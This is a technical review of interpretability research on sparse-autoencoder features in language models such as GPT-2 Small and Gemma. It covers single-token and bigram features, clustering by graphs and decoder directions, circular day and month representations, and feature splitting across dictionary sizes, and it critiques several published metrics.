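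They also labelled the first 21 features of the layer-8 res-jb dictionary by hand. Nine respond to one token, such as "told", "example" or "Pier". Four respond to a set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", and three to a set of bigrams, such as "sorry" or "apologize" followed by any token. The other five depend at least partly on earlier context or have no clear label. A sample of 21 is too small to give a precise percentage, but nine out of 21 is roughly in line with the automatic estimate.

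However, firing alone is weak evidence that a feature detects a token. The authors found that weak activations usually mean the input has little similarity to the feature's encoder vector, and they recommend a minimum activation threshold. The token's position is also a confound, because the token always comes second in the sequence. A feature that fires more readily near the start of a text could pass the test for many tokens, while one that fires more readily at later positions could fail it for a token it normally detects.

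The unigrams that strongly activate each feature were counted, with a threshold of 5, in layer-8 dictionaries of different sizes. Small dictionaries are too small to have features for individual tokens, medium ones have features that each cover several tokens, and large ones have features for specific tokens. An estimate of 35–45% for a dictionary of 24,576 features is therefore weak evidence about one ten times larger or smaller.

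### Why short sequences fill so much of the dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm explain these numbers with one observation about the language model and one about its text. The first is that the last few tokens largely determine the activation vector. They compared the activation at the end of a text with the activation the model produces when it sees only the last n tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens generally give a good approximation at every layer, as measured by cosine similarity. To test single tokens, they took about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens and compared each final activation with the activation for every vocabulary item fed alone. The closest match was the prompt's own last token in more than 20% of cases in every layer and model they tried, including Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 items.

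The model can behave differently when given a close approximation of the vector. The online account of *Tokenized SAEs* states explicitly that the short sequences don't reproduce the model's loss. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, the part of the vector that points in other directions is still 31% as long as the whole vector, so it can carry a lot of information from earlier in the text. But the dictionary's training loss counts squared error, so it mostly rewards reconstructing the large, token-related part accurately.

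Second, some n-grams are far more frequent than others. In OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, about 2,000 n-grams occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one. Training adds up the error over every occurrence, so removing one unit of error from each occurrence of an n-gram seen a million times lowers the loss as much as removing one unit from each of a million n-grams seen once. With a limited number of features, it makes sense for the dictionary to give the most common tokens their own features and make rarer tokens share. The paper predicts sharing mainly between tokens with similar meanings, though one of its 21 hand-labelled features covers "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf", which have no obvious connection.

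If this account is right, the dictionary should reconstruct common tokens more accurately than rare ones, and in layers 5, 8 and 11 of res-jb, the reconstruction error for a unigram does fall as its frequency rises. The trend for bigrams is weaker, perhaps because the most common bigrams, such as "of the", consist of common unigrams that the dictionary reconstructs well. In a related explanation of their first-letter features, Sun and colleagues tentatively suggest that n-gram frequency determines how a broad feature splits into narrower ones.

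Dooms and Wilhelm conclude that these features reflect training-token statistics more than interesting behaviour inside the model. The frequency evidence supports this, but the large token-related component weakens the conclusion somewhat, because it is in the model's own activations. The correlation between frequency and error doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. GPT-2 also learned from text in which some tokens are far more common than others, and it may represent the common ones in a way that is easier to reconstruct. Training a dictionary on the same model's activations with the n-gram frequencies evened out would be a more direct test. Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give each token a separate lookup vector, so that the features don't have to reconstruct it.

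### Gap ratio, purity and whole words

Cho and colleagues start from the other end. They take the 20 strongest activations of each feature, as published on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, and ask whether one word dominates the list. If the two largest activations are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the gap ratio is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{v_1-v_2}{v_1}.$$

Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places filled by the most frequent token, ignoring capital letters and leading spaces. The program also groups inflected forms with the same stem, such as "follow" and "following". A feature qualifies if its gap ratio is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its token is a complete word, which in GPT-2's vocabulary means the token begins with a space.

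Suppose a feature's strongest activation is 10, on " triangle", and its second strongest is 6. Of its 20 strongest activations, 14 are on forms of "triangle" and the other six are on "square" and "circle". The gap ratio is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4 and the purity is 14/20 = 0.7, so the feature passes. Now suppose a second feature fires at 10 on every occurrence of " triangle" and on nothing else. Its purity is 1, but it fails because its gap ratio is (10 − 10)/10 = 0.

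The authors describe the gap ratio as a measure of how sharply the top token dominates, but it would measure this only if $v_2$ had to come from a different token, which the formula does not require. For example, their feature for "follow" has a purity of 1.00, so every place on its list goes to a form of "follow", yet its gap ratio is 0.40. The gap must therefore be between two forms or two occurrences of the same word. Taking $v_2$ from the strongest different word would fix the measure, and the second triangle feature would then score 1.

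This problem probably isn't rare. For one of the res-jb dictionaries, Neuronpedia lists a sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. Any token that makes up more than one in 157,000 of these occurs often enough to fill all 20 places by itself. A feature that fires steadily on such a token will fail, while one that fires erratically may pass.

A smaller problem is that some of the published purity figures don't fit the formula. With 20 places, purity can only be a multiple of 0.05, but the examples include 0.81 for "commenting" and 0.64 for "Parks". Some lists may have been shorter.

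The count also depends on the thresholds and the data. Without the complete-word rule, 4,227 features pass, so the rule removes 91% of them. Relaxing the other two thresholds to 0.2 and 0.5, still without that rule, raises the count to 7,171. Restoring the rule and tightening the thresholds to 0.4 and 0.7 lowers it to 148. When the authors exported the activations again and used the ten strongest, they found 164 features instead of 364. They warn that the two exports aren't on a common scale, so the choice of export could matter as much as the choice of threshold.

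Cho and colleagues call their thresholds conservative, which is true of the combination but not of the gap threshold alone. In randomly generated activation profiles over 20 tokens, 1% have a gap ratio above 0.77, so more than 1%, and perhaps far more, would exceed the threshold of 0.3. Neuronpedia's automatic explanations are better evidence that the rules pick out something real, since they contain the feature's top token for 64% of the selected features, compared with 8% of the others. The selected features may well respond to single words, but the rules miss many similar features.

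### Why the two counts differ

The findings differ most in layer 8, where Cho and colleagues found one single-token feature out of 24,576 and Dooms and Wilhelm found nine among the first 21 they read.

Part of the reason is that a feature can count as reconstructing unigrams without favouring one token. A feature for "weeks", "months" and "years" responds to each word when the model reads it alone, but it may have no token that fills 60% of its list. Word fragments also contribute, since Dooms and Wilhelm include every vocabulary item, and their nine features include ones for "Ste" and "L". The gap rule then removes steady detectors, which should be the same features that the unigram test finds most easily. The unigram test also counts features that respond to an isolated token but mainly detect something else.

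A measure between these extremes gives figures closer to Dooms and Wilhelm's. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that 30% to 78% of the features examined, depending on model, layer and dataset, have more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens.

Cho and colleagues report a prevalence of 1.48%, which is 364 divided by 24,576. This makes the two studies look more similar than they are, because the 364 features come from twelve layers, while 24,576 is the size of one layer's dictionary. Over all 294,912 features, the prevalence is about 0.12%. Layer 0 alone has 331 such features, or 1.35% of its dictionary, so the published figure is roughly right for the first layer but far too high for the model as a whole.

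Even the layer-0 figure, 331 of 24,576 features, is surprisingly low. The res-jb dictionaries take as input the residual stream before each block, so at layer 0 no attention has taken place and the input depends only on the current token and its position. Some features there will cover several tokens or track position, but it seems unlikely that so few detect a single word. Two occurrences of the same token differ only by position at this layer, so a clean detector should give them nearly equal activations and fail the gap test.

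The same flaw may explain why only 5.7% of the layer-0 single-token features are for the 1,000 most frequent tokens, while 66.5% are for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model can handle very common function words through context and that rare words have to share features. Their explanation for rare words agrees with Dooms and Wilhelm, but their explanation for common words can't apply directly to layer 0, which has no context. A simpler possibility is that the more often a token occurs, the closer its two strongest activations tend to be, so the gap test rejects detectors for the most common tokens most often.

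### Layers, model sizes and dictionary families

The activation rules place 91% of GPT-2 Small's single-token features in layer 0. The count drops to 17 in layer 1, 4 in layer 2, and at most 3 in each later layer. Some decline is plausible because attention mixes in information from other tokens after layer 0. Dooms and Wilhelm also find that common bigrams activate more features than unigrams in later layers. But their layer-8 results make it hard to believe that single-token features nearly vanish after the first layer.

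Cho and colleagues also report that prevalence falls as models grow, from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages may not share a denominator. The GPT-2 Small figure is the model's total divided by the number of features in one layer. If 0.47% were calculated the same way, with 16,384 features per layer, Gemma 2 2B would have 77 single-token features in total. But they report 0.50% for its layer 0, which implies 82 in that layer alone. If 0.47% is instead a share of all the model's features, the comparable figure for GPT-2 Small is 0.12%, and prevalence no longer falls steadily with model size. Cho and colleagues caution against reading much into three data points.

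At a model size of 8 to 9 billion parameters, Cho and colleagues find 46 times as many single-token features, relative to dictionary size, in GemmaScope as in LlamaScope. An earlier abstract of the study, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, describes the same gap as a layer-0 result. That description can't be right for the 9B model in the later paper, where single-token features make up about 0.01% of the layer-0 dictionary. A share 46 times smaller would leave LlamaScope with roughly a tenth of a single-token feature in its layer-0 dictionary.

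Much of the difference in counts comes from the detector. LlamaScope's developers converted its TopK dictionaries to JumpReLU after training, and Cho and colleagues attribute LlamaScope's near-zero count to the resulting change in the distribution of activations. They report gap ratios of up to 0.17 for LlamaScope and 0.76 for GemmaScope. The detector's threshold is 0.3, so a LlamaScope feature could respond to a single word and still have almost no chance of qualifying.

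For this reason, they built a second detector that ignores activations. It computes the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the model's input vector for every token in the vocabulary, then calculates the gap ratio of the two highest similarities as before. A feature qualifies if the ratio is above the 99th percentile for its layer and the highest similarity is above 0.2. Here the two values come from different tokens, so steady detectors have no disadvantage.

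The following table shows the counts summed by model and divided by the total number of features in all the layers tested. The BatchTopK dictionaries are community releases.

| Model and dictionaries | Detector | Single-token features | Share of all features | Share of layer 0 | Highest share in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, res-jb | Activations | 364 | 0.12% | 1.35% | 1.35% (layer 0) |
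| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | Decoder | 2,626 | 0.62% | 0.50% | 0.96% (layer 2) |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | Decoder | 4,574 | 0.56% | 0.79% | 0.98% (layer 6) |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | Decoder | 3,206 | 0.75% | 0.54% | 0.92% (layer 8) |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | Decoder | 2,265 | 0.28% | 0.72% | 0.72% (layer 0) |
| Gemma 2 9B, GemmaScope | Decoder | 3,759 | 0.55% | 0.46% | 0.96% (layer 4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | Decoder | 2,872 | 0.27% | 0.85% | 1.00% (layer 1) |

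With the second detector, the 46-fold gap between GemmaScope and LlamaScope shrinks to about twofold. LlamaScope has the higher share in layers 0 to 3 but falls behind in later layers. Its count drops from 328 features in layer 1 to 42 in layer 9 and one in the last layer. The gap between the GemmaScope and BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B is 2.7-fold, which is larger than the gap between GemmaScope 9B and LlamaScope. Both Gemma 3 1B dictionaries are for the same language model, so dictionary training can affect the count, but by a much smaller factor than 46.

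The second detector can count at most 1% of a layer's features as single-token features, however many there are, because it requires a feature to be above the 99th percentile for its layer. This limit undermines a comparison of eight kinds of dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The detector reports between 0.92% and 0.99% single-token features in six of them, which Cho and colleagues take to mean that the choice of activation function hardly matters there, but all six results are close to the maximum. Only the two low results, 0.38% and 0.42%, show much about the dictionaries. They must be low because features above the 99th percentile fail the other conditions, mainly the minimum similarity of 0.2.

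The second detector compares each feature with the model's *input* vectors, but later layers may represent the current token in other directions. If the count falls with depth, as in LlamaScope, this could mean that later layers have fewer single-token features or that those features are less aligned with the input vectors. The detector is more useful for finding clear examples to test than for estimating how many single-token features there are.

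### Testing for particular bigrams

Counts of single-token features don't measure how well dictionaries cover specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, start with a list of bigrams and look for a feature that detects each one. Their method comes from earlier work on neurons and directly addresses the problem that a feature for "security" also fires on "social security".

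They extracted two-word phrases from a billion tokens of web text and kept the 11,614 that occurred at least 3,000 times and had enough counterexamples. From these they took the 1,500 with the highest pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is high when two words occur together much more often than they would by chance. The lowest score on the list is 5.26, or about 190 times the chance rate if the logarithm is natural. The list includes phrases such as "public health" and "prime factors". A very common pair such as "of the" would score much lower, since both words are frequent anyway.

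For each bigram, the test uses 1,600 texts that contain it and 1,600 hard negatives. Half of the negatives have the second word without the first, and half have the first word without the second. Each text ends where the second word is or would be. The program ranks the features by how well they distinguish the two groups, then trains a simple classifier on the best one or the best eight. The score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5. A perfect detector for the second word alone scores 0.75, because it ranks the positives above the half of the negatives that lack the second word and ties them with the other half. A score well above 0.75 therefore requires some sensitivity to the pair.

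The researchers compared transcoders for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B with the models' own MLP neurons in the first six layers, where short phrases are most likely to matter. With a single feature or neuron, the Gemma transcoders averaged between 0.964 and 0.988 depending on the layer, and the neurons between 0.854 and 0.891. For Qwen, the ranges were 0.977 to 0.992 for the transcoders and 0.946 to 0.960 for the neurons. With eight features or neurons, the gap almost closed.

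A second check shows that the neurons are worse bigram detectors than their decent AUC suggests. For each bigram, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the feature with the highest AUC and looked at the text that activates it most strongly in a large sample.

| Model | Units tested | Strongest example contains the bigram |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | GemmaScope 2 transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | MLP neurons | 0.0% |
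| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka TopK transcoder features | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Plain TopK transcoder features | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | MLP neurons | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neurons in the routed experts | 20.1% |

Some bigrams on the list occur only about three times in a million tokens, so chance matches would be very rare. The neurons can score well on the first test because it contains only texts with at least one of the two words. A neuron that responds moderately to "public health" and much more strongly to something unrelated will still separate these texts, but calling it a "public health" neuron would be misleading. Dooms and Wilhelm's test has the same weakness because it also measures whether a feature responds to a phrase without checking what activates the feature most.

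The two Qwen transcoders have about the same AUC, but their match rates differ by a factor of eight because of Matryoshka training, which trains smaller subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. The training method can therefore affect whether a dictionary has a dedicated feature for a phrase, even when it doesn't affect how easily the phrase can be detected from the dictionary's features. A model can also have dedicated neurons for phrases without any dictionary training. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has many small expert networks in each layer and uses only a few of them on each token, a fifth of the bigrams have a matching neuron in one of the experts (last row of the table).

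These figures measure how many bigrams have a feature, whereas Dooms and Wilhelm estimate how many features respond to a bigram. The two can differ greatly. A match rate of 75.6% amounts to 1,134 bigrams, while the six Gemma transcoders have about 1.6 million features in total. Even if each of those bigrams matched a different feature, the matched features would make up less than 0.1% of the total, and the test gives no information about the rest.

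## Grouping features by shared tokens and by direction

Tests for single tokens and particular bigrams find only feature types that someone has already defined. Clustering avoids this limit by grouping similar features first and interpreting the groups afterwards. The groups depend heavily on the similarity measure. Researchers have compared features by the tokens near their activations, by the texts in which they fire together, and by their decoder directions.

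### Features as graphs of nearby tokens

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, represented each feature as a graph of the tokens around it. They took 2,048 features from the res-jb dictionary for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, all active on between 0.1% and 98% of the tokens in a test corpus. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Find up to 200 places where the feature's activation is above its own median, and take a window of nearby tokens (size ten) at each.
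2. Make a node for each of the 30 most frequent tokens in those windows. An edge joins two tokens that occur together at least three times, and its weight is the number of times they do.
3. Label each node with log(1 + c), where c is the sum of its edge counts, sorted into 64 bins. Then replace each label with the weighted average of its neighbours' labels, three times over. A node whose neighbours have labels 40 and 20, with edge weights 3 and 1, gets the new label 35.
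4. Count how many nodes have each label, and compare two features by the cosine similarity of their counts.
5. Compress the similarities into two dimensions and divide the features into ten clusters.

The labels record how often a token occurs with others, not which token it is, so a feature surrounded by brackets and a feature surrounded by French words can look alike. The method could therefore find structure that token lists miss.

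To score the clusters, the researchers classed every token as symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed according to its characters, then gave each feature the most common class among its 30 tokens. Purity is the share of features whose class matches the most common one in their cluster. Purity was 0.760 for the graphs, 0.754 for decoder directions, and 0.854 for plain token histograms, which record how often each token appears in the windows.

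### How little the graphs add

Purity has a floor. If $n_{c,y}$ is the number of features in cluster $c$ with label $y$, then

$$P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c \max_y n_{c,y}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{N}\max_y\sum_c n_{c,y}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of the most common label in the whole sample, so even random clusters can't score lower. The two sides are equal when the same label is the most common in every cluster. That happened in a variant of the graph method with directed edges, where symbolic was the most common label in all ten clusters and purity was 0.754 in every run. So 0.754 is the share of symbolic features, about 1,544 of the 2,048, and the decoder clusters do no better than labeling every feature symbolic.

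The published cluster sizes show what the graphs add to this guess. Nine of the ten clusters are mostly symbolic. The other has 161 features, of which 83 are alphabetic and, by subtraction, about 71 are symbolic. Calling that cluster alphabetic gets 12 more features right, and those 12 are the entire difference between 0.754 and 0.760. The averages over ten runs of the clustering are even closer to the floor:

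| Similarity measure | Overall purity | Features gained over guessing "symbolic" |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 0.757 | About 7 |
| Graphs, edges removed | 0.754 | 0 |
| Graphs, node labels shuffled | 0.768 | About 29 |
| Decoder directions | 0.754 | 0 |
| Co-occurrence counts, compared directly | 0.769 | About 31 |
| Overlap between top-token lists | 0.839 | About 174 |
| Token histograms | 0.853 | About 203 |

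Shuffling the node labels improves the score, so anything the graphs contribute must come from their edges. Token histograms have an unfair advantage because each feature's class comes from the same token counts. But the co-occurrence counts also score higher than the graphs built from them.

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues emphasize alphabetic purity more, which is 0.516 for the graphs and 0.000 for decoder directions. Decoder directions score zero because they produced no mostly alphabetic cluster. The graphs produced one, with 161 features, of which just over half are alphabetic. The researchers also report clusters for scripts, languages and code, but their four classes don't distinguish French from English or code from web addresses. When they counted Python keywords, operators and brackets separately, these made up 33.1% of top tokens in the highest cluster and 29.4% in the lowest,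 which is little evidence of a code cluster.

The test corpus adds to the problem. A program generated its 78,749 tokens from templates for Python, JSON, web addresses, emails, several languages and other kinds of text. The templates repeatedly put the same tokens next to each other, so the graphs partly describe the templates. A feature's class also depends on the tokens around it, so a feature for one word could count as symbolic if the word appears mostly inside JSON, among quotation marks and brackets.

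Two of the robustness checks are weaker than they look. In the first, the researchers report nearly the same clusters for a corpus of Python snippets, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.944 (1 is perfect agreement), but they used the Python text only to choose which features to keep. This removed 18 features, and the similarities still came from the original corpus, so close agreement was almost guaranteed. In the second, they varied the graph settings and found purity between 0.655 and 0.812. Purity can't be lower than the share of symbolic features, so a score of 0.655 is possible only if that share fell too. Each score therefore needs comparing with the minimum possible for its settings.

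The researchers call the study a proof of concept on one dictionary and one layer, and they warn against reading much into the difference between 0.760 and 0.754. They claim only that graphs complement token lists. Even that claim needs better evidence, since the score barely rises above its floor.

### The directions of single-token features

Cho and colleagues took a known feature type and looked for something its decoder directions have in common. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, single-token features have an average cosine similarity of 0.103 to one another, 4.7 times the average of 0.022 among the remaining features. A cosine of 0.103 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so a typical pair is still nearly perpendicular, with a small component in common.

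The model's input vectors may explain that component. Single-token features have a mean cosine of 0.67 with the input vector of their top token, against 0.39 for other features. If the input vectors of whole words resemble one another slightly, features that point towards them will also resemble one another. The detection rules probably contribute too, because they accept only complete words. Without the complete-word requirement, with the other thresholds unchanged, the ratio falls from 4.7 to 3.4. Comparing the features with the input vectors of the same words would show how much of the similarity those vectors leave unexplained.

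Cho and colleagues also estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions in which a set of points spreads out locally. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$, so the distances from each point to its ten nearest neighbours give an estimate of $d$. The estimate is 60.4 for single-token features and 118.4 for the others, which fits the idea that single-token features occupy a narrower region.

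This result is less secure than the cosine similarities. Estimates of this kind tend to be too low when there are few points in many dimensions, and the comparison is between 331 features and more than 24,000. The ratio between the two groups is about 2 at the chosen thresholds, but 15 without the complete-word rule and 18 at stricter thresholds, a jump that is hard to explain. The study also gives an estimate of 31.4 for the last layer of GPT-2 Small, although it counts no single-token features there.

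### The change between layers 0 and 1

The decoder directions for GPT-2 Small change sharply between layers 0 and 1. Cho and colleagues took the subspace spanned by the 50 principal directions of each layer's decoder matrix, then averaged the cosines of the angles between the subspaces of neighbouring layers. Identical subspaces score 1. Layers 0 and 1 score 0.26, barely above the score of about 0.22 expected for two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space. Later neighbouring layers score between about 0.92 and 0.96.

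Individual features show the same break. In layer 0, 86.8% of features have no counterpart in layer 1 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, compared with 16.0% between layers 1 and 2. A change in the model is a more likely cause than the separate training of each layer's dictionary, because the first attention and MLP blocks come between the layer 0 and layer 1 activations, and the later dictionaries match well despite also being trained separately.

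In Gemma 2 2B, alignment is 0.23 at the first transition, 0.34 to 0.42 at the next few, and 0.51 on average at later ones, with no jump to near-perfect alignment. Yet fewer than 5% of features in its later layers lack a counterpart in the next layer. The two measures can disagree because principal directions can shift when the mix of features changes, even if most of the features persist.

Single-token features keep their directions better than other features between layers 0 and 1. Their similarity to their best match is 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for other features. The most persistent pairs between layers 5 and 6 are overwhelmingly single-token features for names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". The activation rules found only two single-token features in each of those layers, so these three examples are further evidence that the rules miss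 many.

### Crystals and lobes

Directions can also encode relations between features. If the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", the four vectors form a parallelogram. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, called such shapes crystals and searched for them in GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They computed the difference between every pair of decoder directions and clustered the differences, expecting each cluster to represent one relation, but found mostly noise.

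They then looked at the model's own early-layer activations for words with known relations. The differences between related words' activations varied mainly with word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", which spoils the country-to-capital shape. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the projection that best separates labelled groups, removed such distractions and made the shapes much clearer. Some improvement is expected because the method uses the relation labels to choose the projection, so a strong test would need word pairs not used to choose it. The result is also evidence about the model's activations, not about the dictionary.

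At a larger scale, Li and colleagues grouped about 16,000 layer-12 features by whether they fired in the same 256-token blocks, using 50,000 documents and no information about direction. With two groups, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English prose. With three, the prose split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. They called these groups lobes and tested whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. The lobes matched direction-based clusters 954 standard deviations better than shuffled labels did. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction scored 74 standard deviations higher than it did with random directions.

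These figures rule out chance, but they don't show that the model has a mathematics region that works as a unit. Suppose the model stores "the", "of" and "mathematics" as three perpendicular directions, and the dictionary learns one feature for "the" in mathematics and another for "of" in mathematics. If each feature puts a weight of 0.6 on the token and 0.8 on the subject, their cosine similarity is 0.8² = 0.64. A lobe would appear because the dictionary included the same subject direction in many features. The link between firing together and pointing the same way is also weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12, which fits this explanation because fewer layers have added context to the activations by layer 0.

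Li and colleagues say they haven't explained why any of these structures form. Later descriptions sometimes claim more than the work found. For example, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues cite it for near-crystalline arrangements of feature vectors and for lobes devoted to Python, biomedical vocabulary or French. But Li and colleagues' search of the dictionary didn't find clear crystals, and the lobes they found are far broader.

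### Circles of days, months and years

Decoder directions may have failed in the graph study mainly because it used only ten clusters. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) divided res-jb features into 1,000 clusters by decoder direction, or about 25 features each. They then reconstructed the activations using one cluster at a time and plotted the results. In layer 7, one cluster's plot showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Other clusters' plots showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

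The sparsity penalty helps explain why a circle appears as a cluster. Two features could span its plane, but most points would need both to be active. Several features, each covering part of the circle, can reconstruct it with fewer features active at a time. Neighbouring features in this set have similar directions.

To find such cases automatically, Engels and colleagues scored each cluster on whether its points break down into two independent quantities and whether many of them lie near a single line. The day, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. When the two scores were combined differently, the months fell to 105th. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret, so circles seem to be uncommon.

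GPT-2 is also an example of why finding a group doesn't prove that the model uses it. On questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, it got 8 of 49 right, and on similar questions about months it got 10 of 144. Guessing among the valid answers would give about 7 and 12. Features in a group have similar directions or fire in similar places, and the group's shape may reflect real structure in the activations. To show that the model relies on that structure, researchers have to change it and see how the output changes.

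Engels and colleagues did this in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which answer most of these questions correctly. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral 7B, the plane they found by clustering dictionary features worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the task. This is good evidence that clustering features can find a plane the model uses, but the evidence doesn't extend to the circles in GPT-2 Small.

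Even in the larger models, the circle may not be a continuous scale. Engels and colleagues saw "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours in Mistral 7B, as if the circle also represented time within the day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a separate "late–early" direction changed it by one to two hours.

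When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, though they caution that such stability isn't yet a proven sign of real states. If they are right, a dictionary with a separate feature for each day describes the model fairly well. They also cite findings that circles can arise from the statistics of text, and that a model can contain a circle without using it in its computation.

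In their test on web text, activations for the same weekday varied widely between contexts, with a spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. The researchers then swapped all seven days into each text and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius. In the plane of the circle, context therefore mostly moved all seven days together, as it would if the model added separate parts for the weekday and its context. The sparsity penalty could still lead a dictionary to learn a token-in-context feature, such as one for "Monday" in a particular kind of text.

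## The same model with small and large dictionaries

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, so a feature type that appears at only one size may depend on that choice. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features (A/0, A/1 and A/2) on the same one-layer model. As the dictionaries grew, several narrower features replaced each broad one, which the team calls feature splitting. When the team plotted the decoder directions from all three runs together, the base64 features formed a tight cluster, as did the Arabic script features.

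### One base64 feature becomes three

A/0 has a single base64 feature, A/0/45, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. A/1 has three that together cover about the same tokens, and A/2 has many more. In A/1, the feature from the earlier proxy test, A/1/2357, fires mostly on letters, and another, A/1/2364, fires mostly on digits. The two predict nearly the same next tokens, but the digit feature gives much lower scores to tokens made of digits.

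This difference comes from the tokeniser, which merges neighbouring digits, so "Bq89mp" becomes "Bq", "89" and "mp". After a single-digit token, the next token therefore can't be another digit, even if the base64 string is random. The dictionary's training loss doesn't include next-token scores, so the lower scores for digits are good evidence that the language model itself makes this distinction.

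The third feature, A/1/1544, had no obvious pattern until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Base64 encodes three bytes as four characters, so they decoded the feature's strongest examples four characters at a time. They found stretches of ASCII text (ordinary unaccented letters, digits and punctuation), which didn't appear in the strongest examples for the other two features. The researchers hadn't expected the model to distinguish between kinds of base64 string, and only discovered this by asking why one context had three features.

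### Linking features across sizes

To link features from different runs automatically, Bricken and colleagues used a masked cosine similarity. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations of two features over many tokens, and let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of tokens on which each one fires. The measure is

$$s(a,b)=\max\big\{\cos(a_A,b_A),\ \cos(a_B,b_B)\big\},$$

where $a_A$ means the activations of the first feature on the tokens in $A$ only. Suppose a broad feature fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow one fires with strength 1 on nine of those. Their ordinary cosine similarity is 9/(10 × 3) = 0.3, which makes them look only loosely related. On the narrow feature's nine tokens, it is 1, so the masked measure correctly links them.

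The team linked two features when the measure exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the graph small enough to read. If both features fire with constant strength, the cosine on one feature's tokens is the square root of the share of those tokens on which the other also fires, so an overlap of about 16% is enough for a link.

In A/0, three features cover mathematics, physics and other technical writing. Related features in larger dictionaries distinguish narrower subjects. They also distinguish "the" from "a", which precede slightly different noun phrases. The links between features don't form a tree, because features merge as well as split as the dictionary grows. The low threshold for linking features may exaggerate the merging.

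The predictions also become narrower in larger dictionaries. The general feature for "the" in mathematics favours words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In A/2, a feature for "the" in machine learning favours "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology favours "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory favours "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". A/4 has over a hundred features for "the", and the researchers saw similar families for "a", "of" and full stops.

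Some of these distinctions are clearly useful to a model, such as whether "die" is the German article or the English word. For "the" in physics, the feature's specific predictions are weaker evidence than they seem that the model stores the combination as a unit. Logit weights are linear, so if the feature's decoder direction is the sum of a "the" direction and a physics direction, its logit weights are the sum of theirs. The feature could then favour physics nouns even if the model stored the word and the subject separately. The evidence would be stronger if the feature's direction had a part that the two separate directions can't account for.

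### Do single-token features disappear or multiply?

Bricken and colleagues (2023) also used feature splitting to explain single-token features, which they took to be merged versions of many narrower features. They found many single-token features in very small dictionaries, where each seemed to fire strongly on every instance of its token. Larger dictionaries contained a variety of features for the token " P" in different contexts, though the team found these by hand rather than with the cosine measure.

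If this is right, features that fire on a token in every context should become rarer as dictionaries grow. Results from GPT-2 Small seem to show the opposite. In Dooms and Wilhelm's unigram counts, larger layer-8 dictionaries have more features that respond strongly to only one or a few tokens. Cho and colleagues report that single-token prevalence rises from 0.8% at four times the width of the residual stream (3,072 features) to 1.48% at 32 times (24,576 features), roughly as dictionary size to the power 0.3. If both figures were calculated by dividing a count across all layers by the size of one layer's dictionary, the comparison still holds, and the count rises from about 25 to 364, or 15-fold for an eightfold larger dictionary.

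The other comparison of dictionary sizes, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, found a prevalence of 0.96% with 16,384 features and 1.00% with 65,536. The detector used there can't give a value above 1%, so this comparison doesn't show how dictionary size affects prevalence.

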